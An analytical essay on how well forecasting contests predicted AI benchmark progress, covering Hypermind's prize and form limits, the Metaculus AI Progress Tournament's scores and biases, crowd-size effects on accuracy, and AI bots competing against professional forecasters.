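The way a contest divides its prize money can distort forecasts, whatever the amount. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), most real competitions rank the forecasters and pay only the top few, partly because one big prize attracts more interest than many small payments. That encourages forecasters to take risks. The winner of a 2017 data-science contest on Kaggle later explained that their method modelled rivals' submissions as well as the games being forecast.

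On a question about a benchmark score, the easiest way to gamble is to enter a curve that is too narrow. Suppose a forecaster believes in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points but enters one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2.5. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the result will land within 3.4 points of the centre about half the time, and the narrow curve will then get the better log score. On average, though, the narrow curve scores about 0.8 worse, because it does very badly when the result lands far from the centre. That should deter a forecaster whose pay rises and falls with the score, but it may not deter someone competing for a single prize, who wins nothing with either a mediocre score or a terrible one.

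The opposite distortion is possible too. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that when the whole prize goes to the top scorer, a forecaster who is far ahead will report less extreme probabilities than they believe, to protect the lead. Organisers often hope that a large number of events will make honesty the best strategy for good forecasters, but Steinhardt's contest had only six questions per deadline.

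Hypermind's forecasters probably had little incentive to chase rank, however. Steinhardt wrote that such forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule, and in its regular market Hypermind divides prizes in proportion to profits. But a fixed prize pool discourages people from sharing what they know, even when the organiser divides it proportionally. Lifland complained in 2021 that the question pages had very little discussion, and blamed the zero-sum prizes. This could matter a lot on a subject as thinly studied as MATH, where one well-informed participant might have changed everyone else's forecast.

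### What the form allowed

Hypermind's form let each forecaster draw one curve for their own forecast. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, May 2021) describes the form, three months before Steinhardt discussed the contest's early forecasts. Forecasters set the curve's peak, standard deviation and skew (how far it leans to one side) by typing numbers or moving cursors. They also drew a second curve predicting what the rest of the crowd would say. To combine the entries, the software divided the scale into a few hundred narrow bins, added up everyone's probability in each bin and rescaled the total. The note's example has 59 forecasters, about as many as Steinhardt's contest.

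The note mentions a minimum standard deviation, which varied by question. The evidence for a maximum comes from people who used the form. Lifland wrote in 2021 that the limits felt arbitrary, varied across questions, and made both the crowd's forecasts and Lifland's own much narrower than they should have been. Next to the MMLU forecast, Lifland had written "Why is the max SD so low???" A participant commenting on *AI forecasting two years in* also recalled that the previous year's form had capped the width of distributions, which "massively constrained some predictions". The cap may therefore still have applied when the forecasters revised their numbers in 2022.

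The effect of a cap depends on how wide a curve the forecasters needed. In a bell curve, the upper end of the 90% interval lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so dividing each miss, measured from the centre, by 1.645 gives the smallest standard deviation that would have put the result inside the interval.

| Forecast | Centre | Result | Miss | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
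| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 | 6.3 points |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 22.9 points |
| MMLU, June 2023 (median in July 2022) | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 | 8.5 points |

A standard deviation of 6.3 points was reasonable for MMLU in 2022. The record was 49.8% when Lifland forecast, and the crowd expected it to rise about 7 points in less than a year. Someone unsure of that gain could easily have wanted a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points. If the form allowed no more than 4 or 5, such people could not enter what they believed. Lifland gave a 40% chance that, without the cap, the result would have fallen inside the 90% interval of at least Lifland's own forecast, and perhaps the crowd's.

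A cap on the width of each person's curve limits the crowd's curve less, because the combined curve is a sum and widens when forecasters disagree about the centre. If every forecaster entered a standard deviation of 5 points, and their centres had a standard deviation of 3.8 points around the average, the combined curve would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 points (the square root of 5² + 3.8²), which is just enough. If their centres had been closer together, the forecasters would have needed wider individual curves.

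Hypermind may have narrowed the forecast again when it combined the curves. Servan-Schreiber and Balick describe a correction that gives more weight to answers that turn out more popular than the participants predicted. For this correction, a forecaster counts as having forecast a bin only if their curve puts a probability of at least 0.05 there. A bell curve reaches 0.05 in its highest bin only if its standard deviation is below about eight bins, which is 4 points on a 200-bin scale from 0 to 100%. Anyone with a wider curve would not have counted in the correction. If Hypermind used this method for Steinhardt's questions, which is unclear, less certain forecasters had less influence on the published forecast.

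### Why a wider bell curve would not have saved MATH

For MATH, raising the cap would not have been enough. A bell curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 22.9 points puts 29% of its probability below zero, but scores cannot be negative. If the form cuts off that part and rescales the rest, the median rises to about 21%. A forecaster whose best guess was 12.7% could not have used a symmetric curve to express both that guess and enough uncertainty.

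A skewed forecast distribution helps only a little. The most lopsided simple case is the right-hand half of a bell curve, starting at the existing record of 6.9% because a record cannot fall. With a median of 12.7%, its 95th percentile is about 24%, less than half of Minerva's score.

A doubtful forecaster needed to combine two cases, a likely one in which nobody makes much progress this year and a less likely one in which somebody does and the score jumps. For example, the forecaster could put 85% of the probability on a narrow bell curve centred on 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and spread the other 15% evenly between 10% and 75%. The median is still about 12.6%, but the 95th percentile is 53%, so the result falls inside the 90% interval.

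Hypermind's single curve could not take that shape. Metaculus' form can, because it lets a forecaster combine up to five bell curves with different weights. Metaculus' *New feature multi modal predictions* presents this as a way to enter fat tails and forecasts with more than one peak. According to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, forecasters can also now put probability beyond the ends of the range, and the basic curve is now logistic, which has thicker tails than a bell curve. A logistic curve has about three times as much probability beyond three standard deviations as a bell curve, though the two hardly differ at the edge of a 90% interval.

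Hypermind's form prevented a good MATH forecast, but the evidence from Lifland suggests that few people there were trying to enter one. Lifland complained about the form more than anyone else on record, yet did not use the maximum standard deviation it allowed on the MATH question for 2022. Lifland thought a Metaculus-style mixture would probably have led to more weight on high scores, but was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above the forecast's 95th percentile. Steinhardt's review mistakenly showed Lifland's curve for a different question, and Lifland said the right one was "not really more flattering".

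An awkward form can also change what people enter, even if it sets no explicit cap. In June 2022, an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, paid 372 people to copy target distributions in 15 or 45 seconds, using one of four forms. One form had three handles for a curve's position, width and skew, much like the controls on Hypermind, and 98% of the people given this form barely touched it on at least four of their 24 screens. Participants also forecast New York's highest temperature on the coming 4 July. The 95% interval around the group's answer was about 23°F wide for people who sketched a curve with the mouse, 42°F for those with the three handles and 66°F for those who typed numbers. The workers were hurried and got no reward for the temperature forecast, so the numbers don't carry over to Hypermind. But the results make it risky to treat the width of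 a crowd's interval as purely a measure of its uncertainty.

### The current score on the screen

The participant who remembered the width cap on Hypermind also remembered that the form plotted current scores. The participant generally liked this feature, but was willing to bet that it had anchored ignorant forecasters too low, by keeping their forecasts close to the scores they had just seen.

Anchoring on the displayed record is consistent with the two large misses, which were both too low. The crowd's forecasts for 2022 were 6 points above the record on MATH and 7 on MMLU, while the actual gains were 43 and 18. Anchoring fits other results less well. The crowd's forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10 was too high, and its MATH forecast for 2025 was 52%, about 45 points above the record. Low forecasts also didn't depend on the display, since Steinhardt, who helped create MATH and already knew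 the record, had expected less progress than the crowd.

The current record is also the sensible starting point for forecasting a future one. Hypermind could have tested for anchoring by hiding the current score from half of the forecasters, but there is no sign that anyone did. So anchoring remains a guess, though a reasonable one for participants who did no other research.

### The group that had more money and a free form

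Steinhardt's best evidence that the payouts, the form and the choice of forecasters didn't fully explain Hypermind's errors was a second forecast. He paid Samotsvety Forecasting about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its good track record and particular interest in AI, and paid a high hourly rate. Its members entered their forecast in Elicit, a tool that didn't limit the shape of the distribution.

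Samotsvety had given about a one in four chance that the record would be at least 50.3% by 2026. Google's Minerva reached that score in June 2022. Steinhardt presumed that a Samotsvety forecast for 2022 would have given a score that high a much lower chance.

Samotsvety also expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd. If 50.3% was Samotsvety's 75th percentile, its median for 2026 was lower, whereas Hypermind's participants, with their small prizes and restrictive form, had forecast 52% for June 2025. The better-paid group's central forecast was further from the truth, although its open-ended form recorded considerable uncertainty on the high side.

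Steinhardt changed the pay, the tool and the people all at once, and Samotsvety answered a different question from the Hypermind crowd, so this was not a controlled experiment. If Samotsvety had done much better, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Since it did no better on the median, the result is evidence against all three explanations together, at least for MATH. But this is one forecast by a few people on one benchmark, and they may have shared sources and assumptions with the Hypermind forecasters.

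### Weak forecasters or little effort

In his first review, Steinhardt doubted that the Hypermind forecasters lacked some obvious skill, because they had done better than he had. He later wrote that the forecasters he got "seemed not super good at AI questions, or else just weren't trying hard enough", and suggested that the main effect of his funding had been to send him to Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open. But he added that the strong, AI-focused forecasters he had hired as a check were surprised too.

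It's unclear from the MATH forecasts for 2022 whether forecasters lacked skill or effort, which would call for different remedies. Lifland clearly made an effort, writing out reasons for every forecast, but still expected less progress than the crowd did.

The MMLU forecast for 2023 is more revealing. Steinhardt published an argument that the median of Hypermind's forecasters was too low, and they had four weeks to react to it. The argument took a few minutes to understand and required no special knowledge of machine learning, yet the actual score still landed far outside their final distribution.

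The width cap is a poor explanation for that miss. A forecast centred on Steinhardt's median of 82% would have needed a standard deviation of only 2.7 points for its 90% interval to reach the result, 86.4%. Hypermind's forecast was centred too low, most likely because participants hadn't read the public arguments, hadn't believed them or hadn't updated old entries. Larger prizes might have fixed some of that, as might a rule that made old forecasts expire.

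The 2022 MMLU miss is the only one that the form could plausibly have caused, and Lifland's 40% is the only estimate on record. For MATH in 2022, a better form might have recorded a little more doubt, but the evidence suggests that the crowd was wrong because it believed, as Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety did, that a benchmark on which the best models scored 7% would improve slowly. In a reply to Steinhardt's first review, one reader argued that people had tried so few models and methods on MATH that even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having worked this out only afterwards.

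## The Metaculus AI progress tournament, 2020 to 2023

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also paid for a broader set of forecasts on Metaculus. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's work, lists a $100,000 contract from July 2019 for work on forecasting machine learning in its grants entry *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. A small invited round followed that winter. The public tournament, described on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* page, opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes and closed in May 2023.

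Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted the questions into four types:

- records on machine learning benchmarks;
- computing power, such as the best graphics chip performance per dollar or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers;
- the number of new papers in a given subfield of machine learning;
- economic indicators, such as the market value of particular technology companies.

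### Prizes and participants

Metaculus set aside $6,500 for essays and $43,500 for forecasts. The forecasting money was for the top five forecasters in each of three rounds and the top five overall.

| Round | Time from opening to result | Open for forecasts | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | about 6 months | December 2020 to February 2021 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | about 12 months | January to March 2021 | $9,000 |
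| Deep Learning | about 24 months | February to April 2021 | $7,500 |
| All three combined | | | $20,000 |

That is about $480 a question, close to the $500 that each 2022 question in Steinhardt's contest probably carried. But Metaculus divided its prizes much less evenly, with $7,500 for first place overall and nothing for sixth. Paying by rank encourages forecasters to gamble, though less so when the ranking covers about 80 questions.

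Metaculus required entrants to forecast at least once on every question in a round to qualify for its prizes. Of the 76 people on the two-year leaderboard on Metaculus' *Contests* page, only 25 forecast on all 26 scored questions, and 30 forecast on just one. A core of regulars therefore supplied most of the forecasts. In Prieto's data, each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the lower figure is about the size of that core.

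Lifland, who had expected slower progress than Hypermind's crowd, came fifth in the two-year round under the username elifland. Part of the score depended on beating the other forecasters, and a mistake that everyone shares does not lower anyone's rank.

### Ninety questions or 111

Metaculus lists 90 questions on the project page, while Prieto counted 111. Prieto's total probably includes more of the tournament's long-range questions, though no source explains the difference. The rules called for about 30 questions per round, and the old contest pages list 29, 29 and 30, which add up to 88. Each round also included long-range questions, which Metaculus called "out-of-sample" because they would resolve after it had paid the prizes. It required entrants to answer these too, so that it could build a dataset covering many horizons.

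The division can't be exact, because some long-range questions also carry the main project's label. One is about how fast the top supercomputer will be in June 2030. Its 50 forecasters put the median at about 52 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), with the middle half of the probability between 21 and 133.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The tournament had opened only two and a half years earlier, so none of the 69 could test a forecast made six years ahead.

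### What the scores mean

Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, the site's own aggregate forecast, as it stood when each question closed. This aggregate gives more weight to people with good records, then makes the combined forecast more extreme because crowd forecasts are usually too cautious. The log score is measured against a flat distribution over the question's whole range, so a flat forecast scores zero.

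The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. The meaning of these scores depends on the base of the logarithm, which Prieto's post does not give. Metaculus uses natural logarithms in its current scores and base 2 in its older ones, and it switched its tournament leaderboards from base 2 to natural logarithms in April 2022. Base 2 is somewhat more likely here, because Prieto used it to explain the score when a reader asked whether higher was better. The table shows results for both bases. Each entry is the typical height (strictly, a geometric average) of the forecast curve at the actual result, as a multiple of the flat curve's height.

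| Questions | Average log score | If base 2 | If natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2020 to 2023 | 0.701 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Invited round, 2019 to 2020 | 1.766 | 3.4 times | 5.8 times |
| All continuous questions on Metaculus | 2.17 | 4.5 times | 8.8 times |

A curve twice as high as the flat one is equivalent to correctly ruling out half of the range and having no idea about the rest. By this measure, the tournament forecasts were equivalent to ruling out about 40% to 50% of the range, and the average Metaculus forecast to ruling out about 80% to 90%. The comparison is rough because question writers choose the range, and a range full of implausible values makes any sensible forecast look good.

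About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat guess. That is better than it may sound, because even perfect forecasters don't beat it every time, as Metaculus researcher Peter Mühlbacher pointed out in a comment on Prieto's post. Someone who gives the correct probability for each total of two fair dice beats a flat guess only two times in three, because the unlikely totals sometimes come up.

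Mühlbacher also thought it was unfair to compare the tournament with the whole site. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the result, which is unusual on Metaculus. Forecasters on other questions could often keep updating until shortly before the outcome. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

Prieto found no sign that longer horizons within the tournament lowered scores, but the data don't rule out a large effect. The 95% interval ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. A drop of 0.002 per day adds up to 0.73 over a year, enough to eliminate the forecasters' entire advantage over a flat guess. Scores also did not rise with the number of forecasters.

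### Bias by type of question

Prieto tested for bias by finding where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If a crowd has no bias and its intervals are the right width, one result in ten should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. For measures where a lower number means faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale, so a high percentile always meant AI had moved faster than forecast. If the results bunch at high percentiles, the crowd underestimated progress.

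One question asked forecasters to predict the June 2021 record on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs. The median forecast was 57.36, with the middle half of the probability between 57.32 and 57.61, so the forecasters expected almost no change in the four months after the question closed. A new paper then raised the record to 58.70. The median was only 1.3 points too low, but the result fell at about the 98th percentile of the forecast, which scored −2.61.

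Across all resolved questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough to pass a standard statistical test. But with 69 results, the test would have detected a problem only if the share of results below some percentile had been off by about 16 points.

Prieto then separated the question types and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by an amount that chance could explain. The combined test missed these errors because they were in opposite directions. For example, if 30 benchmark results fell at the 70th percentile on average and 30 paper counts at the 30th, the combined average would be the 50th, the same as for an unbiased crowd.

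The most important result here is that Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, as Hypermind's forecasters did on MATH and MMLU. Metaculus had a more flexible forecasting form, so the restrictions on Hypermind's form can't explain the low forecasts on Metaculus. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but would not predict that the bias would last, because forecasters had probably learned from it. Metaculus then opened a question on whether it would continue.

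The overestimates are harder to interpret as errors about AI. According to Prieto, the largest misses on computing power came from jumps in graphics card prices, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Many of the supercomputers in the top 500 mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't contain graphics chips. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. For these reasons, Prieto gave little weight to the idea that benchmark scores might be rising faster than AI's effect on the world.

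In contrast, an earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. It combined questions with yes/no, date and numerical-range answers on many subjects, so any average depends on how many questions of each type it includes.

The tournament's forecasters were also overconfident, at least when they expected too much progress. When a result fell below their median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have been four times less likely to be below the 10th. Few of the biggest surprises resembled Minerva's last-minute record on MATH. Prieto looked for similar cases, in which a paper had appeared just before the deadline, and found none.

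### The invited round of 2019 and 2020

Before the public tournament, Metaculus had put similar questions to a group of its best forecasters and some AI safety experts on a separate part of the site. By 2023, 23 of the group's yes/no questions and 11 of its continuous questions had resolved. The group's average score on the continuous questions was 1.766, well above the tournament's 0.701.

Eleven questions is a small sample, but luck alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 1 between the invited group's scores and the tournament's. Half of the tournament's scores lay between −0.165 and 1.502. If the invited group's scores varied about as much, the average of 11 would typically be off by around 0.4. However, the two groups answered different questions. The invited group's questions may have had shorter horizons or more generous ranges, and either would raise the scores of equally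 good forecasters, so expertise is only one of several possible explanations.

Prieto found no evidence of bias in this group's forecasts, but 11 results are too few to detect a moderate bias. An unbiased crowd's average percentile over that many results could easily fall anywhere from the 33rd to the 67th. There were also far too few questions to analyze benchmarks separately.

The average score on the 23 yes/no questions was 0.246. Relative to a coin flip, that is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 59% probability on every question if the score uses base-2 logarithms, or 64% if it uses natural logarithms. There was also weak evidence that the group's probabilities were too close to 50%.

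### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus' record

In March 2023, critics argued that Metaculus did little better than chance on AI questions. The site's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions in the category "artificial intelligence" (lower is better). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the community prediction averaged 0.126 across all subjects.

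Metaculus replied that the critics had used a small part of its AI questions. It found 152 resolved questions by including related categories and the tournament itself. It scored the 88 continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores for forecasts that the result will fall below each possible threshold.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
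|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

(Lower is better in both columns.)

Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is respectable because some questions are hard to predict. When the true chance of an event is between about 30% and 70%, even a perfect forecaster would expect to score worse than 0.207. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

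This is a better defense of the forecasters' calibration than of their knowledge. Someone who answers 50% to every question in a set that splits evenly is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the questions. The 0.25 baseline is also a little easy to beat. About 36% of the resolved yes/no questions in the critics' category had come out "yes", so forecasting that rate every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. Nobody could have known the exact rate in advance, but it is not difficult to guess that most such questions resolve "no".

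The evidence for the crowd is stronger on the continuous questions. Its error was much lower than that of a flat guess (0.096 against 0.172), and when Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the flat guess less than one time in a thousand.

Prieto's description of the tournament as only narrowly beating chance does not contradict this. Unlike the log score, CRPS barely penalizes very confident wrong forecasts like the one on COCO. Metaculus acknowledged in a discussion below its analysis that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions, and that making the aggregate more extreme had added to the problem. On the site's log score for such questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.842 and the simple community median 0.969. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, so some of the tournament's poor average may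 come from the formula that combined the forecasts.

Metaculus was assessing its own product, as one reader noted when asking for the data. Metaculus pointed the reader to its public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger project. Prieto scored the forecasts from the funder's side, with a public spreadsheet, and still found that they beat a flat guess, though by less than the site's usual margin.

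### The same questions on Hypermind

Hypermind ran the tournament's questions in parallel, for which Open Philanthropy paid it $121,124. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the contract to March 2021, the same month as Hypermind's other contract for AI forecasts. Metaculus barred its entrants from also playing on Hypermind, so the two crowds should not have overlapped.

Comparing the Metaculus and Hypermind forecasts would have been one of the best available tests of how much a platform matters. If both crowds had underestimated progress on the benchmarks by the same amount, the error would most likely have come from beliefs that forecasters shared at the time. If only Hypermind's crowd had, the likely cause would have been its format or its participants. Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts, and nobody appears to have published a comparison.

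## How accuracy changes with the number of forecasters

In the AI progress tournament, scores did not rise with the number of forecasters. Combining forecasts removes only the errors that differ from one person to the next, and most of those are gone after about ten people.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that n people forecast a benchmark score and an organiser averages their answers. The amount by which they all tend to lean in one direction is the common bias, b. Around that bias, each person's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The expected squared error of the average is

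b² + r s² + (1 − r) s²/n

The terms containing s are the variance of the average error. The sum of n errors has a variance of n s² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1) r s² from the covariances between pairs, and dividing by n² gives r s² + (1 − r) s²/n.

The table shows the typical error, the square root of the expected squared error, for s = 15 points and r = 0.3.

| Forecasters | Typical error, no common bias | Typical error, common bias of 20 points |
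|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| Unlimited | 8.2 | 21.6 |

Only the last term of the formula contains n, so averaging ten forecasts removes 90% of the error that averaging can remove, for any values of s and r. The rest, b² + r s², is error the forecasters share. The bias term, b², reflects a tendency to miss in the same direction on question after question. The correlation term, r s², reflects surprises that affect everyone on one question but might push the error the other way on the next. Telling the two apart requires results from more than one question.

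Lowering the correlation between forecasters' errors (r) can improve accuracy more than adding forecasters. A hundred forecasters with r = 0.6 have a typical error of 11.7 points, which is larger than that of ten forecasters with r = 0.3. Errors are probably highly correlated among people who read the same blogs and the same few papers.

The formula assumes a plain average of equally good forecasters. Contests more often use medians or weighted combinations, but the formula still gives a rough idea of how much of Hypermind's miss on MATH came from the size of its crowd. With 60 forecasters and the values above, a larger crowd could remove about 1.6 points of error, while the crowd's forecast for June 2022 was off by 37.6 points.

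### What the Metaculus record shows

In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared crowds of different sizes on yes/no questions that lasted less than a year. Dillon used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before late news could settle the answer. The table merges Dillon's ten size groups into five.

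| People who had forecast | Questions | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | 25 | 0.196 |
| 12–22 | 83 | 0.194 |
| 23–45 | 282 | 0.172 |
| 46–90 | 321 | 0.170 |
| 91–181 | 114 | 0.137 |

(Dillon puts the number of questions at 626, but the groups add up to 825, and the write-up doesn't explain the difference.)

In a straight-line fit, each doubling of the crowd improved the Brier score by 0.012. At that rate, going from 8 people to 128 would improve it by 0.048, about the difference between perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%. The 95% interval for the gain per doubling ran from −0.002 to 0.026, which includes zero, so bigger crowds may have brought no gain.

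The comparison also doesn't separate crowd size from the kind of question. Several of the questions with the largest crowds were about the 2020 US elections and COVID-19. Popular questions may be easier than obscure ones, which could explain the large improvement above 90 forecasters. But a popular political topic can also attract many inexperienced forecasters, making a large crowd look less accurate than it would on another subject.

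Dillon followed 163 questions as their crowds grew to between 32 and 90 forecasters. The average Brier score improved from 0.236 with two people to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. The crowd quadrupled each time, but the second improvement was less than half the first. Dillon concluded that a forecast by 10 people deserves about as much confidence as one by 30.

One possible reason accuracy improves slowly with more forecasters is that late arrivals copy the existing median, which at the time could earn points on Metaculus with little work. Rethink Priorities found little sign of this. Copying should narrow the range of the middle half of forecasts as more people arrive, but that range stayed close to 21 percentage points wide from 4 forecasters to 32. The median also kept moving, by about 7 percentage points on average between the 16th and the 32nd forecaster.

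When a question is followed over time, its crowd grows as new information arrives. The 32nd person may forecast a week after the second and know more, so the improvement from that information can be mistaken for an effect of crowd size.

Nikos Bosse, who has worked for Metaculus, used individual forecasts to compare groups of different sizes on the same questions, so differences in popularity or difficulty between questions cannot explain the result. Bosse took yes/no questions that had drawn at least 150 people in the first quarter of their life, picked a random group of 5, 10, 20 or more of those people, and worked out what the community prediction would have been with only that group. Bosse did this 5,000 times for each group size.

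Larger groups were more accurate. Each doubling seemed to improve accuracy by roughly the same proportion, so going from 100 people to 200 helped almost as much as going from 10 to 20. Larger groups were also more consistent. Groups of five were sometimes excellent and sometimes terrible, but this variation fell steeply up to about 30 people and changed little after that. Bosse did not give precise figures for the average gain because they depended on which questions were included.

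A roughly logarithmic gain, which is about the same for each doubling of the group, is larger than the formula predicts. Under the formula, going from 10 people to 20 removes 5% of the error that averaging can remove, and going from 100 to 200 removes 0.5%. The difference is again most likely due to when people forecast. A random group of five often misses the newest forecasts, while a group of 100 nearly always includes some, and the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight. Bosse thought the method slightly overstated the gain for this reason. On one question, larger groups scored worse because people who forecast in March were further from the truth than those who had forecast in February.

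Bosse's result also applies only to adding forecasters similar to those already taking part. An organiser who advertises a question on social media attracts different people, who may forecast better or worse.

### Why the AI tournament showed no effect

Prieto found no link between crowd size and accuracy in the AI progress tournament, whose questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters. With the values in the example above, going from 25 forecasters to 100 lowers the typical error from 8.6 points to 8.3, or from 21.8 to 21.7 if the forecasters share a bias of 20 points. For a bell-shaped forecast of the right width, even the larger of these gains would improve the log score by only 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the base of the logarithm. The tournament's scores varied so much that luck alone would typically shift the average of 69 of them by about 0.15. The tournament therefore could not have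 detected an effect of the expected size.

The null result is therefore compatible with Dillon's and Bosse's findings. Dillon found accuracy gains mostly below ten forecasters, and every question in the tournament had at least ten. Bosse found that accuracy kept improving in larger crowds, but part of that improvement came from fresher forecasts, and Prieto compared forecasts at the moment each question closed.

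Manifold, a play-money prediction market, uses a similar cutoff. Its public calibration page leaves out markets with fewer than 15 traders, on the grounds that traders beyond that number don't significantly affect calibration, though calibration is a weaker test than accuracy.

These thresholds come mainly from yes/no questions, while most benchmark questions need a numerical answer. Neither Dillon nor Bosse studied numerical questions, and both thought the results might differ for them. Numerical questions also attract fewer forecasters. Among Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, the median numerical question had 38 forecasters and the median yes/no question had 75.

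Thirty-eight forecasters are still well above the thresholds, as were the 60 or so on Steinhardt's Hypermind questions. The Metaculus question on QuALITY had 11, and more might have helped, though more by making the forecast steadier than by improving the average. The width and tails of a distribution are also harder to estimate than its middle. With 11 people, one or two who see a real chance of a sudden jump can determine whether the combined distribution has a tail at all, and the studies of yes/no questions cannot show how often that happens.

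### Choosing better forecasters instead of more

An organiser who cannot find more people can look for better ones. In the example without bias, ten selected people match a crowd of a hundred if their individual errors are about 9% smaller (13.7 points instead of 15). Five people need errors about 16% smaller. If the crowd has a common bias of 20 points, a smaller improvement is enough, provided that the selected people share less of the bias. Ten people with a bias of 18 points have a typical error of 20.2 points, compared with 21.7 for a hundred people with a bias of 20.

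Skill differences this large exist. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in a Hindustan Times report on AI forecasters, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But organisers have difficulty identifying such people in advance from a limited record in which luck plays a part.

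Mannes and others (2014) compared selected crowds with whole crowds in 90 data sets and found that the selected crowds did slightly better. A Metaculus analysis of up to 1,033 yes/no questions found less support for selecting forecasters. For each question, it ranked people by their record before the question opened, then recalculated the community prediction using only the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30.

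The best five forecasters did worse than everybody else combined. The best 30 beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with 100 or more, no selected group beat the full crowd on average. Dropping the people with the worst records made the forecast slightly worse.

Part of the explanation may be that a small group's forecasts become outdated. Metaculus scored forecasts over the whole life of a question, and a large crowd is likely to include someone who has just read the news. Ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon might be more accurate than 200 ordinary ones that day but less accurate over two years. The ranking was also imperfect. New users start with a slightly negative reputation, so dropping the lowest-ranked people removes newcomers as well as poor forecasters.

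The Metaculus Prediction, which weights all forecasters by their track records, beat the other methods in most of the comparisons, but it did worse than the simple community median on numerical AI questions.

Selecting skilled forecasters also costs money. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety $2,500 for one forecast, half of what Hypermind's entire crowd received for a question with four deadlines. Nobody seems to have good data on whether a fixed budget buys more accuracy when it is spent on five skilled people at a high hourly rate or on a prize pool for 200 volunteers.

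### AI forecasters as contestants

Organisers can now also add AI programs, usually called bots, as forecasters. In Metaculus's FutureEval contest series, bots answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records. The bots search the news, reason about the question with one or more language models and submit a probability or a probability distribution.

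Metaculus compares teams of bots and professionals with a head-to-head score. It divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100, so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top 10 bots scored −0.26 on average that season, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

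A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the analysis of the spring season, reports that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Beyond ten, the score got worse until it levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus chose the team members using only questions that the professionals hadn't answered, so luck on the questions used for the comparison did not affect which bots made the top ten.

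Adding bots made the combined forecast less accurate, but adding people on Metaculus did not, probably because of who joins. People can skip a question they know nothing about, but the 65 bots that Metaculus itself ran in the spring answered 307 of the 327 questions on average. These bots used the same short prompt with different models, some of them much weaker than the best available. If weaker models make similar mistakes, the median of a hundred of them moves towards those mistakes.

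Bots have also done well against ordinary contestants. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

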